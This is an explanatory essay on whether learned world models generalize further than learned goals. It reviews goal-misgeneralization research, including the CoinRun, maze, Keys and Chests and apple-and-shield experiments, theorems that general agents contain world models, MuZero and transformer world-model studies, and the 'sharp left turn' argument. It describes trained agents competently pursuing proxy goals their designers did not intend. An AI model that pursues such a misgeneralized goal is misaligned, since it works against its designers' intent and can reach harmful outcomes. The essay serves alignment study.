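# Whether world models generalize further than learned goals

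## What the claim says and the terms it uses

In AI safety research, the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment is about how a trained AI system behaves in situations unlike those in its training. Capability is the ability to bring about outcomes, whatever they are. Alignment is agreement between the system's goal and the goal its designers intended. Researchers call a difference between the training situations and later ones a distribution shift, and a system generalizes if it keeps working under one. The claim is that after a large enough shift, a system will tend to keep its skills, including its ability to plan, but use them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

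People often make a similar claim about what the system has learned, saying that its world model carries over to new situations but its goal doesn't. The world model is whatever the system has learned that lets it predict what happens next, including the results of its own actions. The goal is whatever the system's choices aim at, whether or not anyone intended that. This version is easier to state exactly, but it differs slightly from the claim about capability, because being capable also takes some skill at finding plans.

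### A planner in three parts

A planner is a system that compares possible actions by predicting and scoring their results. It needs a model of how the world changes, a way of scoring outcomes, and a search over actions.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model as any approximation, with error inside a fixed bound, of the function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together, and that its meaning is still surprisingly unsettled. The narrower definition from Richens and colleagues is the useful one here because it includes no goal. They describe the environment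 as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, but leave out the rewards.

A reward function R scores each outcome with a number. For each available action, the search sums P(s′ | s, a) × R(s′) over all next states, then picks the action with the highest total. For longer plans, it chains the predictions together and adds up the rewards along the way. In Zhu's version of the objective, the dynamics depend on the environment and the reward depends on the task, so a new task does not change the dynamics.

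Zhu assumes for simplicity that the agent has the right reward function, R, but the claim is about systems that have to learn what to aim at. The designers' reward function scores outcomes while such a system is trained. The system itself learns a reward model, which is an estimate of how good an outcome is, or perhaps just a set of tendencies that work like one. What it learns can differ from the designers' reward function in any situation that training never covered.

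Suppose a warehouse robot learns in a building where the charging dock is always by a blue wall. Its designers give it a reward of 1 for docking and subtract 0.01 for each step of the route. Two routes lead to the dock. The short one takes 10 steps but crosses a loading area where the robot gets blocked 30% of the time. The long one takes 20 steps and succeeds 95% of the time. A good world model gets these odds about right, so the search computes an expected reward of 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 for the short route and 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 for the long one, and the robot takes the long route.

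No training run separated the dock from the blue wall, so reaching either one earned the same reward. Reaching the wall is therefore a possible proxy goal, meaning a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.

Now someone moves the dock to the other side of the building. If the robot learned the proxy, it still calculates a value of 0.75 for the long route to the wall, which is correct by its own scoring. It plans the route perfectly and arrives 95% of the time. By the designers' scoring, the trip is worth −0.20, and the battery is running down. The robot's map may even include the dock's new position, so its search can consider a plan that ends there, but the robot's scoring gives that plan only the penalty for the steps.

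A robot can instead have the right goal and a wrong map. Its reward model scores docking, as intended, but its world model still places the dock at the blue wall. It also drives to the wall, so someone watching that first trip couldn't tell the two robots apart. On arrival, the robot with the wrong map finds no dock where it predicted one, whereas no prediction has failed for the robot with the wrong goal. If the robot with the wrong map can update its map, it will look for the dock elsewhere.

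### Two ways to fail

Crossing the two kinds of failure gives four cases:

| | Goal generalizes | Goal fails to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability generalizes** | The robot finds the moved dock and charges | The robot plans a perfect route to the blue wall |
| **Capability fails to generalize** | The robot aims for the dock, but a wrong map takes it elsewhere | The robot aims for the wall and gets stuck on the way |

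The table goes back to *2-D Robustness*, a short note that Vlad Mikulik published in 2019. Researchers had usually treated robustness as a single quantity, how well a system keeps working in situations unlike its training. Mikulik proposed two axes, capabilities and alignment, and pointed out that more robustness isn't always good, because we might prefer that some systems become totally confused in a new situation rather than competently pursue the wrong objective.

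*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in a single agent. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on a reward signal, to teach the agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they swapped the expert for a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot around the obstacles as skilfully as before and accumulated negative reward. The agent could observe its past reward, so it had the information it needed to stop and explore. Standing still or moving at random would have been better, usually scoring 0 or 1.

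The top right cell is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a proxy goal after a distribution shift. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) argues that this may be more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

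World models can also be wrong. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested world models trained on expert demonstrations of pushing a block to a target. In the demonstrations, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it, and a model can learn that regularity instead of what each action does. When the researchers changed the task to avoiding the block, the model performed poorly, even though the physics was the same and the movements were familiar. A planner that relied on this model would make bad predictions even though its goal was good.

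The bottom row of the table is less clear-cut than the top, because when a robot gets stuck in a doorway, it's hard to say where it was heading. Inferring goals from behaviour is also difficult more generally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that there is no unique way to split a policy (a rule for choosing actions) into a planning method and a reward function. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, and neither does preferring simple explanations. The robot at the blue wall might be seeking walls and planning well, or seeking docks and planning badly. Choosing between these descriptions requires an assumption about how the agent plans.

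Some people who commented on Mikulik's note worried that if the split is arbitrary, there is no reason to use two axes. The best reply was that researchers usually have more to go on than behaviour, because they can run experiments on the system. Shah and colleagues' definitions rely on such experiments. They call a model capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a small amount of further training, quickly gets it to do the task well. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without tuning. So if a few training runs with the dock in new places are enough to fix the robot, it already had the skill but lacked the goal. Langosco and colleagues use a statistical test instead. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization when the agent earns little of the intended reward and its movements are more probable if it is optimizing some reward function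 than if it is a mechanism optimizing nothing.

Neither definition requires an explicit reward model inside the network. Shah and colleagues say that theirs doesn't require an internal representation of a goal. I think of the three-part planner as an idealized case. Real systems may have parts that correspond only roughly to P and R, and then "the goal failed" describes behaviour and may not match anything inside the system.

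### The claim of 2022 and three ways to read it

The claim's usual wording comes from *AGI Ruin*, a June 2022 list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to end in catastrophe. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." The argument is that questions about the world have something close to a single answer, and training corrects wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made the same claim that year. He argued that many kinds of training push a system towards the same general competence but don't determine what the system uses it for. He expected capabilities to suddenly start working far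 outside training while alignment did not, and he called this point the sharp left turn.

Both versions apply only to systems whose capabilities have begun to generalize widely, so a narrow system that fails in a new setting is not a counterexample. Neither text contains a long argument for the claim. In the same year, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind collected nine arguments for it and seven against.

Such arguments are hard to weigh partly because "further" can mean several things. Commenters discussed this in 2023 under *New roles on my team*, a hiring post from the funder Open Philanthropy. One defended the claim on the ground that all data comes from one lawful universe and so teaches the same facts, while human values are complex and arbitrary. Another replied that the claim sounds as though skills work in a wider range of environments than honesty or niceness do, which the defence had not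 established. The second commenter suggested that the point might be that, by default, training a system with human feedback on diverse tasks gives it general skills but not robustly good dispositions. The first commenter agreed.

The claim can be read as being about range, meaning that skills work in more situations than good dispositions do. One could test this by moving a single system further and further from its training and recording where its skills fail and where its honesty or obedience fails. Results like those of Nam and colleagues count against any version in which world models carry over everywhere. There is also a decent argument that dispositions carry over to more situations than skills do, since a robot whose goal really is to dock still has that goal in a building it can't navigate. In *Sharp left turn discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes gives this as the optimists' case, in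 which a robust motivation to be obedient can guide an AI in a wide variety of situations. He says the pessimists respond by asking whether the AI has that robust motivation in the first place.

That question belongs to the reading about training, which the commenters settled on. That reading can be true even if good dispositions generalize very well once a system has them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the asymmetry between world models and goals. Earlier theoretical work showed that an agent must learn the true causal dynamics of its environment to be robustly capable there, but that result takes the agent's goal as given. Two different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour afterwards.

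The relevant evidence is what ordinary training produces when nobody has arranged for it to go well or badly. A game-playing agent that learns to run to the end of the level when it should fetch a coin shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but not how often it will. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, address that question more directly by varying the training. They trained 108 agents, some in one stage and some in two, to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes, and then gave the agents pairs of objects to choose between. For about 90% of the held-out pairs, one score per object was enough to predict which object an agent would reach more often. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

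This is good evidence that training can produce coherent goals that the reward did not determine. It is weaker evidence that training produces wrong goals, since most of those pairs had no right answer. Evidence against the reading would be a record of systems that, without special effort from their designers, kept pursuing the intended goal in cases where a plausible proxy would have led them to act differently.

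The last reading is that the gap opens when capability jumps. Someone could accept the point about training and still expect the gap to appear gradually, in weak systems, where designers can find it and fix it. Testing this reading would require comparing behaviour before and after a large gain in capability, with the same alignment methods in place, to see whether previously good behaviour failed. Soares said in advance that a language model's good answers to moral questions would be weak evidence either way. He admitted that, inconveniently, people who doubt the view now may go on doubting it until it is too late. Byrnes argued similarly that the models of early 2025 could not settle the matter, because they lacked the open-ended learning by which people build new knowledge on old without outside help. A commenter objected that if progress is continuous, each generation of models is a test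 of the methods for the next, and a sudden failure with no warning would be surprising. The value of existing models' good behaviour as evidence on timing therefore depends on whether capability jumps at all.

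## How far a learned world model carries over to new situations and tasks

A learned world model is more likely to carry over when only the task changes than when only the world changes, because a new task leaves the dynamics the same. If the model is accurate everywhere, the planner only needs a new way to score outcomes.

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on recordings of a dot moving through simple rooms and mazes, with no rewards in the data. The model turns each image into a list of numbers and predicts how that list changes with each action. To send the dot to a target, a planner searches for the actions that minimize the sum of predicted distances to the target. To make the dot avoid the target, the researchers flipped the sign of that sum and retrained nothing. The planner handled the new task, and it also performed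 best of six methods in mazes whose layouts were not in the training data.

The models that Nam and colleagues trained only on expert demonstrations failed at a similar switch. When Sobal and colleagues removed every trip through the door between two rooms from their planner's training data, its success rate at reaching the other room fell from about 80% to 34%. One rival method, which has no dynamics model, stayed at 100%.

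### Why a general agent must have a world model

Sobal and colleagues built a world model into their system. Many capable systems have no separate world model, only a policy that maps observations directly to actions. Richens and colleagues proved that such a policy still contains a world model if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state, doesn't act at random and receives its goal as an instruction. The simplest goals are to bring about some state now, at the next step or eventually. A chain of n such sub-goals has depth n, and "or" can join several chains into one goal, such as a robot's goal of either repairing a machine or finding an engineer.

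The theorem also assumes some competence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy, where δ is the failure rate. This is called a regret bound because it limits the agent's regret, or shortfall from the best policy. If the best policy succeeds 90% of the time and δ is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

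The proof extracts the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose the warehouse robot gets across the loading area 70% of the time, and we want to estimate that rate without looking inside its network. We give it the goal of either turning left now and then having at most k of its next 100 crossings succeed, or turning right now and then having more than k succeed. If k is 50, a competent robot turns right, and if k is 90, it turns left. It switches at a k somewhere near 70, which gives an estimate of about 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

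A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, but only where both bets have a reasonable chance. With more crossings, the share that succeed gets closer to 70%, so that range shrinks as a fraction of the total. The error in the recovered probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most about 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one with a failure rate of one half. At depth 10,001, even the second agent's error is at most 0.01. So an agent that often fails at long tasks still needs an accurate model, as long as its failure rate is bounded.

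The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, a perfect agent at depth 101 could be off by more than four times that probability, so it need not have learned that the event can happen. Richens and colleagues also proved that there is no guarantee for an agent whose goals all concern the next step, since its policy can be optimal and contain no information about the transition probabilities.

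Real agents rarely meet a bound that covers every goal, so Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, but the world models recovered from the agents were still accurate on average. The models' error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret stayed low.

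*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result now covers agents that choose partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half. Above that, an agent could choose between the two bets by coin toss and still meet the bound, so its choices would give no information. Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for agents that don't randomize, such as r successful crossings in a row against s failed ones. With these bets, the error shrinks roughly as log n / n, faster than before.

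The result extends to partial observability, where the agent sees only part of the state, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals still refer to the real states and have no deadline, so after choosing a bet, the agent can wander at random until the required events have happened. It may reach its goal without being able to tell that it has. It only needs to know which bet was better. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals concern only what it observes would not need to know the hidden world, and that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. The extension adds to the mathematics, but it doesn't show that an agent with a camera and a deadline has an accurate model of what it cannot see.

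### New goals need less knowledge than new surroundings

The theorem covers a single environment. The goals vary but the transition probabilities stay fixed, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate in any other environment. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

Suppose a red lamp in the warehouse lights up whenever a pallet blocks the loading area. A robot that has learned how the lamp and pallet change together can plan for any goal in that building. It doesn't need to learn which causes the other, and the transition probabilities generally don't determine this. If an electrician then disconnects the lamp, a robot that has learned only the old pattern may take a dark lamp to mean a clear route, even if it passed every test in the theorem. A robot that has learned that the pallet causes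 the light will not make this mistake.

The theorem shows that an agent that can already achieve many goals has a model, but it gives no reason to expect that training will produce such an agent. It also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. Like the earlier result about causal dynamics, it takes the agent's goal as given. It therefore supports only the half of the claim about world models, and only for agents that have had to serve many goals.

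### MuZero on new levels and new tasks

A system that learns from a single reward can manage with a much less complete model of the world. The best-known example is MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model. The model predicts future rewards, the value of positions (the total reward to expect from them) and which moves the search will favour, but not what the next screen or board will look like. Researchers call a model value-equivalent for a set of policies if it gives the right value for each of them. Such a model can ignore the colour of a wall, for example, if the colour never affects the reward.

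This blurs the separation between P and R in the three-part planner, because the reward determines which parts of the world the model has to represent. A new reward may depend on something the model could safely ignore under the old one.

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), Anand, Walker and colleagues tested MuZero on both kinds of change. For new surroundings they used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their own levels. Agents trained on 500 levels of each game, then played new levels with the same rules and rewards. The researchers scaled each game's scores from 0 (the minimum) to 1 (the maximum).

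A Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action without a model and was built to match MuZero in everything but its model-based parts, scored 0.36. Adding a learned model without planning raised the score to 0.45, so learning to predict helped even when the agent didn't use its predictions to choose moves. MuZero, which also plans, scored 0.50. The largest gain came from self-supervision, which is additional training to predict observations, or the network's own later representations of them, without using the reward. Reconstructing the image raised MuZero's score to 0.57, and the best self-supervised method raised it to 0.64.

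Self-supervision barely helped agents that had seen only 10 levels, but it helped a great deal with 100 or more. The researchers also trained decoders to turn the model's internal state back into images. In one game, ordinary MuZero's predictions five steps ahead did not preserve the character's exact position, while those of the version trained on reconstruction did. Reward alone did not teach MuZero to capture even the task-relevant information very well, though in principle that is all a value-equivalent model needs.

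For new tasks they used Meta-World, a simulated robot arm with 50 tasks such as pushing or picking up objects. Agents trained on 10 tasks (the ML-10 benchmark) or 45 (ML-45) and then attempted tasks with new reward functions. These were their success rates:

| | Training tasks | New tasks, no further training | New tasks, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ML-10 | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
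| MuZero, ML-10 | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| MuZero with reconstruction, ML-10 | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| Q-learning, ML-45 | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| MuZero, ML-45 | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| MuZero with reconstruction, ML-45 | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

MuZero did better than Q-learning on the new tasks, but its success rate still fell by about three quarters. The arm and the physics were the same, so this seems at first to count against the idea that a world model can serve any goal.

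Anand and colleagues suggested several explanations. The model's training data came from attempts at the old tasks, so it may have been inaccurate in situations that only arise in the new ones. Learning from the old rewards may also have made the model's representations too specific to those tasks. MuZero's memory of only 15 frames may have made it harder to identify the new task. Even an agent that already knows the dynamics must explore to discover the new reward, and the researchers thought this exploration might be the main bottleneck.

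MuZero has to predict rewards itself, so until it has trained on a new task, it plans with reward predictions from the old ones. Even a perfect model of the arm would not help it much. We can't tell from the table whether the poor results come from a bad world model or from outdated reward predictions, but the reconstruction results are a hint that it was the second. Training the model to reconstruct images, which had improved it in Procgen, made almost no difference on new tasks before fine-tuning, as one would expect if the problem were mostly the reward predictions. Sobal and colleagues' planner avoided this problem because the researchers wrote the new score themselves.

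Fine-tuning raised success rates again, but it took 10 million steps, a fifth as many as the original training. Agents that had trained on the old tasks learned faster than agents starting from scratch, which Anand and colleagues called weak positive transfer, but they still needed much more training after the goal changed.

### A new goal takes the agent to new places

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the model's accuracy separately. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple problems: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned.

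The predictions were good for actions the agent was likely to take, especially over short stretches. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. In the cart and spacecraft problems, a model from early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the policies the agent adopted later, when it was more skilled. This makes such a model not much help in finding better policies.

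He and colleagues next removed the learned policy that normally guides MuZero's search, so that it treated all actions alike. With the true dynamics, this unguided search could find good actions. With MuZero's model, it worked to some extent for the cart and failed completely in the other two environments. Besides saving time, the policy had kept the search among familiar actions, where the model was accurate. Without the policy, the search can also favor actions whose value the model overestimates.

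These experiments kept the reward the same, but they suggest why changing it causes problems. Even if the world's dynamics stay the same, an agent with a new goal acts differently, so it relies on parts of the model that its old behaviour rarely tested. Zhu similarly warns that training policies inside a learned simulator works only as well as the simulator predicts trajectories unlike its training data.

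Evidence from robotics is more encouraging. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) describes WorldEval, a method for testing robot policies inside a learned world model instead of on a real robot. The policies' rankings in the model correlated strongly with their real-world rankings. Ranking policies is easier than predicting their success rates, though, because a model can get every rate wrong and still put the policies in the right order.

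### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

Language models learn by predicting the next token, usually a word or part of one. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether this kind of training produces a coherent model of the world. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on directions for trips between places in Manhattan. One network learned only from shortest routes, and another learned from random walks through the streets.

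Both networks, one trained on shortest paths and the other on random walks, were excellent by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible. A simple readout of that network's internal state correctly gave the current intersection in 91% of cases. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cautions that readouts like this can make a world model look sound when it isn't, as happened here. If two trips have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward routes should be open to both. On a measure of this consistency from 0 to 1, the shortest-path network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network scored 0.50. The map the researchers drew from the random-walk network's directions had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't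 exist.

The researchers then forced detours by randomly replacing some of the network's chosen turns with other legal ones. For the network trained on shortest paths, a 1% chance of replacement at each step cut the share of valid trips from 99% to 69%, and a 10% chance cut it to 8%. The network trained on random walks still completed 97% of its trips when half of its turns were replaced. Its map was far from perfect, but its training data had included wrong turns and the routes that followed them.

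Next-token training, much like MuZero's reward, leads a network to keep what it needs for the training task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed this with the board game Othello in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They took networks that had learned to predict moves and trained them a little further on small sets of new questions about the board. The networks tended to give the same answer for different boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to reproduce the board, it often produced one with some pieces wrong but the same legal moves as the real board.

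Part of what a transformer learned by predicting moves in a board game carried over to a new task. It could then be trained to identify which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer trained from scratch. Networks whose answers followed the true state of the board more closely also tended to do better on new questions like this one.

The same researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, even in systems it had never seen. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law of gravitation determines from the masses and the distance, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. When they applied the same search to a simple predictor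 that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

The paper also reports a small test of three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor, and none of the resulting formulas was Newton's. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and all three models could certainly have stated Newton's law if asked. The test shows only that they didn't apply the law to unlabelled numbers without being prompted to. This is weak evidence about what their world models contained, and even weaker evidence about the models that have replaced them.

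Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with the planets to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the network treated neighbouring positions as unrelated. Even after 20 billion tokens, it represented positions in space only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not learn the law of gravity. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to its training examples so that small errors would not build up as it predicted further ahead.

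When this network could see a long stretch of the orbit, it learned to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, roughly as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. When the researchers let it see only the last few positions, it learned to represent the force instead. Those positions are enough to apply Newton's law, because over short intervals the next position depends only on the current one and the one before. Both networks could predict orbits, but only the one limited to recent positions had learned something it could use to calculate a force. The training data fit both methods, much as the warehouse robot's rewards fit both the dock and the blue wall.

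## Experiments in which an agent keeps its skills and pursues the wrong goal

If two reward functions agree on every situation in training, every action earns the same feedback under both. Which one a system learns then depends on something other than that feedback, such as the design of the network. This problem is called underdetermination.

Shah and colleagues give an example without a neural network. An assistant learns to book flights by watching a customer, Alice, choose. It assumes that she scores each flight by a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it searches for weights that reproduce her choices. Her true weights are −1 per unit of price, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night. In one training example, she takes a non-stop night flight priced at 7, which scores −10 by her true weights. She turns down a one-stop night flight priced at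 4, which scores −12, and a one-stop day flight priced at 8, which scores −13.

The weights +1, −5 and +2 give scores of 9, 1 and 3, so they predict the same choice, and they also fit the other training example. Alice took the non-stop flight both times, so her choices show that she dislikes stops but give little evidence about her preferences on price or night flights. An assistant that learns these weights will act as if she likes expensive night flights, and it can book the flight she would like least.

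*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives a general version of this. Training is ambiguous between the intended reward function and another one if the same policies are best for both in every training situation. Suppose this is the case, and that in some new situation every policy that is best for the other function does very badly by the intended one. Then a training method that may return any agent that is fully competent in training may return one that competently pursues the wrong goal in the new situation.

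The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and its condition on the training method is strong. Real methods have an inductive bias, meaning they favour some solutions over others. If that bias favours the intended goal, the ambiguity does no harm. The theorem shows that a wrong goal is possible, but we need experiments to find out what learners' biases favour.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

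Langosco and colleagues list two preconditions for an agent to keep its skills and pursue the wrong goal. First, training has to be varied enough to teach robust skills, because otherwise agents tend to memorize sequences of moves that only work in training. Second, a proxy has to correlate with the intended reward during training but not afterward.

Both conditions are easy to meet, because almost every real problem requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Langosco and colleagues therefore think that the result depends mostly on inductive bias. They expect agents to favour proxies that involve simpler features than the intended goal, or that they achieve more often.

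The formal version of their statistical test compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through the new environment: an agent optimizing some reward function R, or a "device", a policy d that optimizes nothing. Nobody knows in advance which reward function or device it would be, so each explanation is an average over all the candidates, weighted by a prior η:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

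p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

These averages are called the agent mixture and the device mixture. A policy counts as goal-directed if the agent mixture is larger, on average, for the paths the policy takes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the policy is pursuing a reward function R, given a path τ, as proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

The researchers checked the definition on a small grid, where each candidate reward function pays 1 for reaching one particular square. They calculated both mixtures for four kinds of path. In the table, a lower value of −log p means that the explanation makes the path more probable:

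| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after the starting point moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition classifies these cases correctly, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable as environments grow, and it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals. For their video-game experiments, Langosco and colleagues instead proposed a goal that would explain the agent's behavior, and in one game they tested it against an alternative.

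Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that a little tuning be enough to make the system achieve the intended goal in the new situation. If an agent heads skilfully for the wrong place and a little tuning would not get it to the right one, its behaviour can still be goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability.

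### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a Procgen game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and skilfully made its way to the end of the level.

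An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its score can be misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the standard way on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that cycled randomly between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right. The trained agent's small lead may just come from avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the coin was behind the trained agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

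Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and then made the coin invisible. Their agent's reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had been hitting the coin by chance. In the original experiment, however, Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than they estimated an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have had some influence on where the agent went.

Armstrong and colleagues used the game to present a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. The algorithm collected images from 50 of the new levels, without any rewards, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person can then settle what the original training left open by looking at a typical image for each function and picking the correct one. A single answer is enough only because the algorithm has already narrowed the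 possibilities to two. After further training on the coin function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that pursued the average of the two functions, and so needed no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

### Which proxy an agent learns

The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how much reward to expect from the current position. During training, the actor learned from the critic's estimates. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies.

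The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different points in levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. The critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, but the actor walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The critic's proxy for the goal was reaching the wall, and the actor's was moving right.

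So there is no single answer to what this agent's goal was, even though it behaved coherently. The result also suggests that learning the right reward may not be enough, because an actor trained with a critic that assigns value to the right thing could still learn a proxy.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in two kinds of maze. In the first, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In the second, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines, since the target in training was always both yellow and a line.

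Colour mattered more than shape in this maze, but shape generally mattered more for the agents that Brown and Young trained. Both teams used the same algorithm to train agents to learn mazes from images, so a rule like "networks prefer colour" can't be relied on to predict an agent's preferences.

Brown and Young did predict them from the agents' training histories. In their model, each object has a value v, the sum of the agent's values for its colour and its shape. If the object is the only one in the maze, the probability that the agent reaches it before time runs out is eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). Training on an object pushes v towards a fixed level. The model also includes a table of how quickly agents come to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others.

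This helps explain why the order of training matters. Suppose an agent first learns to reach black crosses and then red ones. It already values crosses, so the value of a red cross starts close to the fixed level, and the second stage adds little value to red. Brown and Young saw this kind of blocking in their agents. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two.

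The version the researchers fitted to all 298 agents has only 57 parameters, so inductive bias in this simple setting is regular enough to forecast. However, they tested only one kind of network in one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once.

### Proxies that training could have ruled out

In CoinRun, the proxy matched the intended goal perfectly during training. The match was looser in Langosco and colleagues' third game, Keys and Chests, but the agent learned the proxy anyway. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the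 screen.

Shah and colleagues found something similar in a grid game where an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and it got fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes. Training had rewarded apples and never shields, so it contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. But an agent that always prefers shields does well for the first 25 steps, so training did little to correct that preference. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

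The distribution shift can also come from the agent's own progress. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. While the agent was still clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it had become skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a misgeneralized goal of chopping as fast as possible. It's about as natural to say that the agent hadn't yet learned how trees grow back, and it's hard to choose between these descriptions for an agent without a separate world model.

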